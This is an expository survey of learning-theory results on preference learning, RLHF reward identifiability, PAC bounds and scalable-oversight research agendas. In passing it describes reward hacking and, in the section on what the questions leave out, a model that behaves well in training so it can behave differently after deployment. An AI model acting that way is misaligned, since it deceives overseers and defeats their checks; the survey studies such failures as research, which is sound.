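# What learning theory can guarantee about preference learning and the oversight of AI systems

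## The questions put to learning theorists, and the terms they use

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data and how much data it needs. Theorists prove that, under stated assumptions about where the data come from and which answers the learner considers possible, a certain number of examples is enough, or that no number is. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Learning theory applies to alignment because the usual ways of steering a language model are themselves learning problems. People compare or grade a model's outputs, a learner infers from these judgments what people want, and further training pushes the model towards it. Theorists can ask whether the judgments are enough to identify what people want at all, how many judgments are needed, how much harm a wrong inference does, and what happens when the judges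 understand less than the model they are judging.

Some alignment researchers have set out to recruit theorists to work on these questions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave a keynote in October 2025, written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argued that the field should write its problems down in the languages of the disciplines that might solve them, and say what each formalisation captures and what it misses. Irving also asked for more "spherical cows", physicists' term for deliberately unrealistic models. Such a model isolates one feature so that theorists can prove things about it, but the insight may not hold in a real training run. Most of the theory of preference learning consists of models of this kind, so its assumptions deserve as much attention as its theorems.

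### Rewards, policies and decision processes

Theorists usually model an agent that acts over time as a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build one from six parts:

- a set S of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state;
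- a distribution μ₀ over starting states;
- a reward function R, which gives a number to each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, and J(π) is the expected return of π. An optimal policy maximizes J.

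Two people with the same rewards can rank two policies in opposite orders if they discount future rewards differently. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another earns nothing for ten steps and 2 at every step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and about 7, so the first policy is better. With γ = 0.99, they are 100 and about 181, so the second is better.

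A language model fits this frame in two ways. In the first, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (the word or word fragment that the model produces). In the second, which is simpler, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the process ends there, so discounting is not needed. Much of the theory of preference learning uses the second version, where a reward function r(x, y) scores response y to prompt x.

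Nobody can write down the reward r for "a helpful answer". Developers therefore learn a proxy reward or write one by hand, and optimize it in place of the true reward, which is the one people have in mind.

### Preference training

The standard way to learn a proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations and usually keep a frozen copy as the reference policy π_ref. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred responses higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score highly under the reward model while staying near π_ref.

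The second stage needs an assumption about how comparisons relate to rewards. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which sets

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal rewards split annotators' preferences evenly, a reward gap of 1 gives a 73 to 27 split, and a gap of 3 gives 95 to 5. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function r that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write this as minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, the fitted gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 agree, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite estimate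 exists. This is one reason theorems in this area tend to assume bounded rewards.

The formula does not distinguish between 27 annotators who made a mistake and 27 who want something else. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

For the last stage, the policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

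The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π drifts away. If the optimization succeeds perfectly, the result has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). (Halpern and colleagues put 1/β where this formula has β, so in their notation a large β means a weak penalty.)

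A small β turns small differences in the reward into large differences in behaviour. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.2, annotators would split 55 to 45 between them. The trained policy gives the higher-scoring response 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.02. It favours that response just as strongly if the gap of 0.2 is an estimation error.

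### What a guarantee looks like

A reward model that fits the comparisons in its training data may not predict new ones. The classical framework for studying this problem is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives its general form, which has a class of candidate functions, a loss that scores each candidate on each example, and a distribution D that supplies independent examples. The learner must return a candidate whose expected loss on new draws from D is close to the lowest in the class. "Approximately" refers to the accuracy ε, the excess loss allowed, and "probably" to the confidence 1 − δ, which is below 1 because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees,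 with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold.

For a finite class the calculation takes a few lines. Take 1,000 candidate rules for predicting which of two responses a certain judge prefers, and suppose that one of the rules is right about this judge every time. This supposition makes the setting realizable: the truth lies in the class the learner considers, and the labels agree with it. The learner collects m comparisons and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of comparisons agrees with m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so the chance that even one of them survives is below 1,000 · e^(−εm). This is at most δ as soon as

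m ≥ (ln 1,000 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 comparisons are enough. A class of a million rules would need only 369, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the class size.

This result depends heavily on realizability. If no rule is always right, the learner can only try to come within ε of the best one. The usual argument, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to each rule and then sums over the rules, requires 2 ln(2 · 1,000/δ)/ε² comparisons, or 9,765 for the same ε and δ. Human comparisons are noisy, so preference learning needs a version of realizability that allows for chance. This version assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that annotators choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

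Both counts hold for every distribution D, because the derivation requires only that the draws are independent and that D stays the same after training. Other theorems give sharper numbers but hold only for particular distributions, such as Gaussian inputs.

Counting candidates does not give a useful bound for a large neural network. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the realizable formula gives a figure of some 220 billion comparisons. Theorists have subtler measures of a class's richness, which can be finite even when the class is infinite. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that the bounds from these measures are often too loose to explain how well modern networks generalize.

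A mistake bound caps the total number of wrong predictions a learner makes, without assuming any distribution over examples. Examples arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. For the 1,000 rules, again in the realizable setting, a learner that follows the majority of the rules that have been right so far makes at most 9 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the best mistake bound any deterministic learner can achieve for it.

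Developers train a reward model in order to optimize a policy against it, so accurate prediction is only part of what matters. Regret is the expected true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy the developers end up with. In online reinforcement learning, where an agent collects its own data, theorists add up regret over time. Chen and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, a bound on this cumulative regret converts into a PAC guarantee.

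Low prediction error does not by itself give low regret. The PAC guarantee applies to comparisons drawn from D, typically between responses of the reference policy, and optimization moves the policy towards responses that D may rarely contain. Coverage describes how well the data include the responses that a good policy, or the policy under evaluation, would produce. One common measure is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the reference policy gives a certain response once in a thousand times and the trained policy gives it half the time, the ratio for that response is 500. There is a 13.5% chance that the response never appears in 2,000 samples from the reference policy, and a reward model that scores it far too high can still predict nearly every comparison in the data correctly. Chen and colleagues count limited coverage among the fundamental difficulties of offline learning, where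 the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind does not show that the loss was the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary trajectories on wide roads slightly better than model B does, but handles rare hazards much worse. Because hazards are rare, A can have the lower imitation loss while being catastrophically worse at driving safely. More data would not help, since the failure remains even when the learner finds the exact minimum of the expected loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single objective with a population of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution and threshold, and asking whether a system that meets a sample of the requirements also meets the rest. This makes part of the problem statistical, but someone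 still has to ensure that the requirements represent what people want.

### Two lists of questions

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), by Joar Skalse, who was then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, is the more focused of two prominent lists of questions. The first question is whether to state goals as ordinary reward functions, as several rewards at once, in temporal logic or in some other way. Skalse regards reward functions as probably reasonable, and argues that reward optimization deserves special attention because it is the only method that does not tie a system to what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them, but one that invents new strategies needs something like a reward to maximize. The later questions build on this choice. How similar must two specifications be before it is safe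 to optimize one in place of the other, and how should one measure the similarity? What happens when they are less similar than that? Which learning methods converge to a good specification, how much data do they need, and how badly do false assumptions about people affect them? If a specification comes with a bound on its error, how should one optimize it?

UK AISI's list belongs to a grant programme, *The Alignment Project*, which opened on 30 July 2025. The first round drew more than 800 applications and led to 60 grants, in fields that UK AISI says include learning theory. The programme's page for theorists, *Learning Theory*, covers eight areas, two of which overlap with Skalse's agenda. One is scalable oversight and preference learning, meaning how to reward the right behaviour where people cannot efficiently judge it. The other is specification error and reward hacking, where a system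 scores well on a proxy measure without doing what its developers wanted.

Between them the lists ask about four things.

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, exactly or up to harmless changes. Skalse asks whether RLHF, run forever, would end with a good reward function. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the constant, but it does not affect the optimal policy either. Other ambiguities matter, and UK AISI asks about a hard case in which rewards depend on states of the world that the system never observes. False assumptions about the feedback are also an identifiability problem, because more data does not correct them. If a method assumes exponential discounting but the person discounts hyperbolically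 (steeply over short delays, less so over long ones), it may still settle on an answer, and Skalse asks whether that answer would be mostly right or worthless. This may be the most important item on the list in practice, because every method relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology that nobody will get exactly right.

Learning theorists are most familiar with questions about how much data is needed. Skalse asks for PAC-like bounds for reward learning. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) asks a more basic question, namely for which classes of reward functions a finite sample of preference data is enough to improve on a reference policy. The sharpest results so far concern much simpler systems than language models. Chen and colleagues work mostly with processes that have finitely many states and actions, described by a table in which each entry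 is a separate unknown. Even for these processes, theorists settled the minimum sample sizes for several major models only very recently.

Working out how much harm an error in the reward function does requires a way to measure the error, and the Euclidean distance between reward functions is a poor measure. For two responses, the rewards (0, 1) and (0, 1,000) give the same ranking but are 999 apart, while (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) give opposite rankings but are only about 0.0014 apart. Given a better measure, Skalse asks whether true reward falls smoothly or sharply as the proxy gets worse, and how the loss depends on how hard one optimizes. UK AISI wants to split the updates of an RLHF run into those that raise true utility and those that raise only the proxy, and then bound how far the two diverge over a long run. It also asks for an algorithm with controlled regret in non-realizable environments,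 meaning ones outside the class the learner considers, that contain irreversible traps.

UK AISI asks more about supervision by a weaker judge than about any other topic, and Skalse asks less about it than about any other. One approach is weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels in the hope that it becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge who could not have found the answer alone. UK AISI wants to know when such methods work, how large the remaining errors are and whether an adversary could exploit them. A companion page, UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, separates label error, which comes from the limits of human judgment, from generalization error in the reward model. The finite-class calculation above assumes a judge who is never wrong, so it covers only generalization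 error. Proofs about debate often describe an equilibrium, a state in which no debater gains by changing strategy, and their guarantees don't apply if training stops in some other state. UK AISI also asks what to do about the rare errors that an average-case guarantee permits, and whether a system could abstain on the cases where it might make them.

### What the questions leave out

Skalse thought a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic in perhaps one to three years if the agenda got a bit more attention. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying what people want. Inner alignment is whether the trained system adopts the goal that training rewarded or another goal that happened to produce the same behaviour. Skalse said that the agenda does not help with inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem, and that it has little to offer interpretability, the study of what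 goes on inside a trained model.

UK AISI lists inner alignment as a separate area, alongside training dynamics and inductive bias, and the PAC framework shows why. A PAC guarantee bounds the error of the chosen function on examples from D. Many functions can meet the same bound but behave differently everywhere else, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, its optimizer and the order of its data, none of which appear in the finite-class argument. A model that behaves well throughout training so that it can behave differently after deployment would also satisfy the guarantee, as long as D contains only situations that the model takes to be training.

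## Identifiability: which reward functions the data can tell apart

A learner with unlimited data can rule out every reward function that would have produced different data, and no others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function f from a reward function R to the data R would generate. The data might be a policy, a ranking of trajectories (runs of states and actions) or a probability for each answer to a comparison. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same data for both, and the invariance partition of f is the division of all reward functions into these groups. A learner that fits the data perfectly may return any reward function in the same group as the true one.

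Some of this ambiguity does no harm. An application is also a function of the reward: g(R) might be the set of policies that are optimal under R. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

Suppose the data rank three responses from worst to best, and the reward functions (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) both fit the ranking. The ranking is enough to pick the best response, but not to choose between the middle response and an even gamble on the other two. The gamble is worth 5 under both reward functions, while the middle response is worth 1 under the first and 9 under the second. Further computation does not help, because anything computed from the data leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as the data do.

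Skalse and colleagues assume that the environment is known and has finitely many states and actions. They also assume that the learner has an exactly correct model of how people produce the data, which is a very strong assumption.

### Changes to a reward function

We can describe a group of reward functions by the changes that turn one member into another, and five kinds of change are enough for most of the results. In the formulas, S′ is the random next state after action a in state s.

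- **Potential shaping:** R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states.
- **S′-redistribution:** E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state and action.
- **Positive scaling:** R₂ = c · R₁ for some c > 0.
- **Zero-preserving monotonic change:** R₂ puts all transitions in the same order as R₁ and is zero exactly where R₁ is zero.
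- **Optimality-preserving change:** for some function Ψ of the state, E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

Potential shaping can change the reward at each step a lot without changing how policies rank. After discounting, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the −Φ(s′) added at the next, so over an infinite run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The total discounted reward therefore shifts by the same amount for every run from a given start.

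S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. It also allows any reward on transitions that have probability zero. In an optimality-preserving change, Ψ serves as a new value function. The best actions must stay best, but the differences in value between the other actions can change freely.

### What each kind of data determines

Most models of behaviour start from Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest Q. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), so it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. A maximum-causal-entropy agent follows a similar formula, but its Q is the expected return when its later actions are also random, plus a bonus for that randomness.

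A noisy comparison of two trajectories follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with returns in place of rewards. In a noiseless comparison, the trajectory with the higher return is always preferred. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory. The table gives the theorems of Skalse and colleagues for the case where α and γ are known.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
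| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action in every state | Optimality-preserving changes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Maximum-causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
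| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; at most zero-preserving monotonic changes and those same rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least everything in the row for noisy ones, and positive scaling |

The last two rows are only bounds. For fragments, the exact answer depends on the environment.

Noisy answers carry more information than perfect ones if the error rate depends on the gap between the two fragments' returns. A learner can then infer the size of the gap from the error rate, whereas perfect answers reveal only which fragment is better. The result for noisy fragments comes from comparing a single transition x with the empty fragment, whose return is zero. Annotators choose the transition with probability P = σ(R(x)), so R(x) = ln(P/(1 − P)), and P determines the reward exactly. This depends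 on the precise form of the noise, and on annotators being able to say whether they would rather have one step happen or nothing.

Nearly all of these sources provide enough information to find an optimal policy if the environment stays the same. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because when outcomes depend on chance, the best action can depend on the size of the differences in reward, as in the gamble above. Other aims require more information. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is optimal, but under RLHF's KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer can't know the reward's scale without knowing how noisy the annotators are.

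Economists had met the problem with behaviour earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994. In the economists' model, with α = 1,

log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

so choices reveal differences in Q and never its level. One estimator in the same work returns the true reward plus γE[V(S′)] − V(s), where V is the agent's value function. This is potential shaping with Φ = V, and the sum works out to log π(a|s). In other words, one reward that fits the behaviour perfectly is "do whatever the person did, in the proportions in which they did it".

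Economists often want to infer beliefs as well as rewards, which makes identification harder. Knowing the reward can help. For example, a tennis server presumably gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the choice of serves can reveal what the server believes about the odds of winning.

### The same data in a changed environment

Suppose a courier can take the main road, for a reward of 1, or a shortcut on which the parcel arrives early half the time and breaks half the time. The true reward is 4 for an early parcel and −4 for a broken one, and a second reward function swaps these two values. The shortcut's expected reward is 0 under both functions. Under either one, an optimal courier takes the road and a Boltzmann-rational courier with α = 1 takes the shortcut 27% of the time, so no number of demonstrations can tell the two functions apart.

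Then the shortcut deteriorates, and nine in ten parcels carried over it break. It is now worth −3.2 under the true reward but 3.2 under the second, so a system that learned the second reward takes the shortcut.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any choice of target values for each state and action, some reward function fits the old data, in the sense that it differs from the true reward only by S′-redistribution, and has those targets as its expected rewards in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The theorem allows rewards of any size, which matters for small changes. If the chance of breakage rises from 50% to 51%, a reversed reward misleads the courier only if it assigns more than 50 to a broken parcel. If rewards must stay between −4 and 4, the chance of breakage has to pass 62.5% before a reversed reward can mislead the courier.

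Letting rewards depend only on the state and action eliminates S′-redistribution, as Skalse and Abate point out, but this helps only if the true reward has that form. The courier's reward can take that form if "early" and "broken" become states that pay out one step later, but the ambiguity remains. Potential shaping can still swap the payments of 4 and −4, because the courier has no decisions left once the parcel has arrived, so the courier's behavior reveals nothing about the rewards in those states.

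Changing the discount rate causes a similar problem. Suppose a reward differs from the true one by potential shaping at γ = 0.9 and is then used at γ = 0.99. The shaping terms no longer fully cancel, and the remainder acts as an extra reward of −0.09Φ(s′) for entering state s′. This extra reward could be any function of the state, because Φ could be.

Comparisons of outcomes do better here, because one question about early and broken parcels is enough to detect the reversed reward. But comparisons fail for outcomes that were impossible during training, such as a stolen parcel on a route that used to have no thieves.

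### Comparisons of single responses

The Bradley-Terry formula shows in two lines why comparisons of responses to one prompt cannot reveal a constant added to all their rewards. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. Then

σ(r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) + c(x) − r(x, y′) − c(x))
= σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

Each prompt therefore has its own free constant, which also cancels from the KL-penalized policy when the probabilities are normalized.

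The offset c(x) matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer might keep only training examples that score above some threshold, or have the system decline to answer when its best response scores below zero. Both procedures depend on c(x), which the annotators' preferences don't determine. The offset also matters in conversations, where a response influences the next prompt. Suppose an assistant can answer now for a true reward of 2, or ask a needless question for 0 and then earn 1 at the following prompt. If the learned reward adds 5 at that second prompt, asking the question earns a total of 6, while answering earns only 2.

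*ResponseRank* (2025) connects this to a classical condition. For a fixed set of items, comparisons determine Bradley-Terry scores up to one overall constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Comparing responses only within prompts splits the graph into separate pieces. A neural network with shared parameters still produces scores for every piece, but how scores compare across pieces then depends on how the network generalizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the reward behind them is only partly identified.

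Asking for some absolute judgments is one way to resolve the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has a mean reward and a spread, to allow for differences of opinion. Comparisons alone determine even less in this model than in Bradley-Terry, because one can shift all the means, or stretch means and spreads together, without changing any preference probability. Judgments about whether a response clears each of two fixed thresholds determine both its mean and its spread. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgments put a response above the first and 50% above the second, then a normal distribution of rewards has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Such judgments would also determine c(x) if annotators applied the same thresholds to every prompt, which seems doubtful for prompts as different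 as a request for a poem and a question about tax.

### Three failures of the partial-return model

Most methods assume that people compare short segments of behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that, even if people do judge this way, unlimited comparisons of equally long segments can fail to lead to a reward with the right optimal policies in three cases.

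The first is noiseless preferences. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but if the 11 is replaced with 9, the safe action is better. The three outcomes rank the same in both cases, so noiseless comparisons of them can't show which action is better. The same problem arises without chance. Suppose leaving a place directly gives −2, while a detour takes two steps that give −0.5 each, so the detour is better. If each step gives −1.5, a single step still beats the direct exit in a comparison, but the detour now totals −3, so leaving directly is better.

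The second case is tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. Adding a constant to the reward of every step adds the same total to any two segments of equal length, so it changes no preference probability, with or without noise. But the constant can reverse the optimal behavior. An agent that loses 1 per step should reach the goal quickly, while one that gains 1 per step should avoid it forever. In grid worlds of this kind, Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically unless they corrected for this problem.

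This is consistent with the table, where noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Skalse and colleagues get that stronger result because they allow comparisons between fragments of unequal length, which reveal the constant.

In the third case, segments are one step long and the discount rate γ is unknown. A one-step segment involves no discounting, so the comparisons give no information about γ, even though the optimal policy can depend on it. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of preference learning, in language models, have segments of length one. Not knowing γ is harmless if the whole response is the single step and nothing follows it, but it matters when a developer uses the same reward to plan over a long conversation.

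Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, where V*(s) is the best return available from state s. (Regret is usually defined for a whole policy rather than a segment.) They prove that this model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state, and those actions determine the optimal policies. In the gamble, the two risky outcomes tie, and they rank above the safe one if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

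The theorem relies on the strong assumption that annotators can already recognize optimal behaviour. This held up fairly well in a simple delivery game, where the regret model predicted online workers' preferences better than partial return did and led to better policies. The assumption looks much less safe for tasks that people give to AI systems because they cannot do them well themselves.

### More environments, or a cautious choice

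Skalse and colleagues show that if each of two data sources can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But within a single environment, most sources fail to distinguish similar sets of reward functions, so varying the environment is more promising.

The courier shows how this works. Write e, b and w for the rewards of an early parcel, a broken parcel and the main road. A Boltzmann-rational courier with α = 1 takes the shortcut 27% of the time when half the parcels break, and 1.5% of the time when nine in ten do. Taking log-odds gives two equations:

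0.5(e − w) + 0.5(b − w) = −1
0.1(e − w) + 0.9(b − w) = −4.2

The solution is e − w = 3 and b − w = −5, which is the true reward up to one constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally in 2021 that demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Skalse and Abate note that the theorem concerns maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators and rewards that depend only on the state and action.

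When data are finite, the requirement that the environments be "sufficiently different" is a real restriction. If the second environment had broken 51% of the parcels, the courier's rate of taking the shortcut would have fallen from 26.9% to 25.4%. A sampling error of 1.5 percentage points could hide this change.

An optimal courier's demonstrations show only which route it prefers, with no choice rates to measure. Amin and Singh therefore studied a learner that can choose the environments. Such a learner could vary the chance of breakage to find the point where the courier switches to the road, which here is 37.5%. Each demonstration can halve the remaining range, so ten of them locate the switch to within a tenth of a percentage point. The switching point determines the three rewards up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

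These experiments are hard to run with real people. Nobody can change a person's discount rate, the person has to know how the new environment works, and their preferences have to stay the same throughout. Even a small change, such as minding broken parcels more in winter, would make the equations invalid.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept the ambiguity and try to limit the loss it can cause. They call the set of rewards consistent with all the feedback the feasible set. Common methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action, policy or estimate whose worst-case loss over the feasible set is smallest. That worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the intended use.

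We can apply this to the courier when nine parcels in ten break and we know only that the rewards for early and broken parcels average 0 and lie between −4 and 4. Always taking the road could lose 2.2, if the reversed reward is true, while always taking the shortcut could lose 4.2. Taking the shortcut about 34% of the time limits the loss to 1.44 whichever reward is true. This cautious choice still breaks some parcels because the evidence leaves open that the courier may want them broken.

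Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint. They prove that the samples and computing steps it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided some reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin. In their demonstration, on a small road with three kinds of object, the true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.2 with a worst-case error of 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary feasible reward. But the range contains zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy was better. The guarantee also fails if the true reward is outside the feasible set, which can happen after a single wrongly modelled answer.

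### Rewards that rank all policies alike

Training rarely reaches an optimal policy, so a developer may want a learned reward that ranks every pair of policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. These changes preserve the ranking because potential shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, S′-redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive factor. It follows that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals enough to rank all policies in that environment, while an optimal demonstrator generally does not.

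Of the three changes, only S′-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. The other two, shaping and scaling, preserve the ranking of policies in every environment, but they are not the only changes that do. Skalse found an example. Let R₁ be zero except that action a in state s₀ earns 1 if it leads to s₁ and 0.1 if it leads to s₂. Let R₂ have these two numbers swapped. Under both rewards, policies differ in value only by how often they take action a in s₀, with earlier occasions counting for more. More is better under both, unless a never leads to s₁ or s₂, in which case all policies tie. The rankings therefore always agree, but no combination of shaping and scaling turns R₁ into R₂.

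Older results address a different question, in which one adds a term F to a reward without knowing what the reward is. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) cites the classical theorem that only potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, since any other F changes them for some reward in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an F that preserves the optimal policies for every reward also preserves the full order of policies. Neither conclusion follows when the two rewards being compared are fixed in advance.

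Skalse conjectured that if two fixed reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment, then they also rank all policies the same way in every environment. The conjecture excludes pairs whose optimal policies do not depend on the environment.

The claim is false as stated. Suppose an agent in a starting state can wait or take one of two roads, each of which may end in a river. Under R₁, ending in the river gives a reward of −1 on the first road and −2 on the second. Under R₂, it gives −2 on the first and −1 on the second. All other rewards are zero. Whatever the transition probabilities, the best possible return is 0, and taking a road is optimal exactly when that road never ends in the river. R₁ and R₂ therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment, and those policies do depend on the environment. But if both roads always end in the river, the first is better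 under R₁ and the second under R₂. Excluding actions that are never optimal would not help, since each road is optimal in some environments.

The underlying problem is to find exact conditions under which two given rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment. It looks open, and nobody appears to have published a solution by early December 2026. The closest recent work is *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026), which characterizes the pairs of transition functions that make the same actions optimal for every reward. Skalse's problem instead fixes two rewards and varies the environment.

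## What feedback reveals when the overseer is modelled wrongly

The identifiability theorems assume the learner knows exactly how people turn what they want into choices. In practice, people make systematic mistakes, judge work they have only partly seen, and disagree with one another.

### Goals and planning flaws

Suppose a person says they want to stop smoking but smokes every evening. They may want to stop but lack the willpower, or they may enjoy smoking but dislike admitting it. More strangely, they may want to avoid smoking above all else but always pick the option they consider worst. They may also have no preferences and do and say everything from habit. All four explanations fit both what the person does and what they say.

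*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this by splitting a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's competence and biases, and the observed policy is π = p(R). The learner knows π and the environment perfectly, and has to work out p and R.

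If the planner p, which maps reward functions to policies, can be anything, then every reward function is compatible with any observed policy π, because p could ignore the reward and always return π. Whatever the learner then does, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can be flawed in all of them.

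Impossibility results of this kind usually go away once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this one does not. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that outputs both (Kolmogorov complexity). Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come within a few lines of code of that minimum:

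- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Reversing the sign of the true reward and adding a second reversal inside the true planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and it lengthens the program by a few characters. A preference for simpler programs therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

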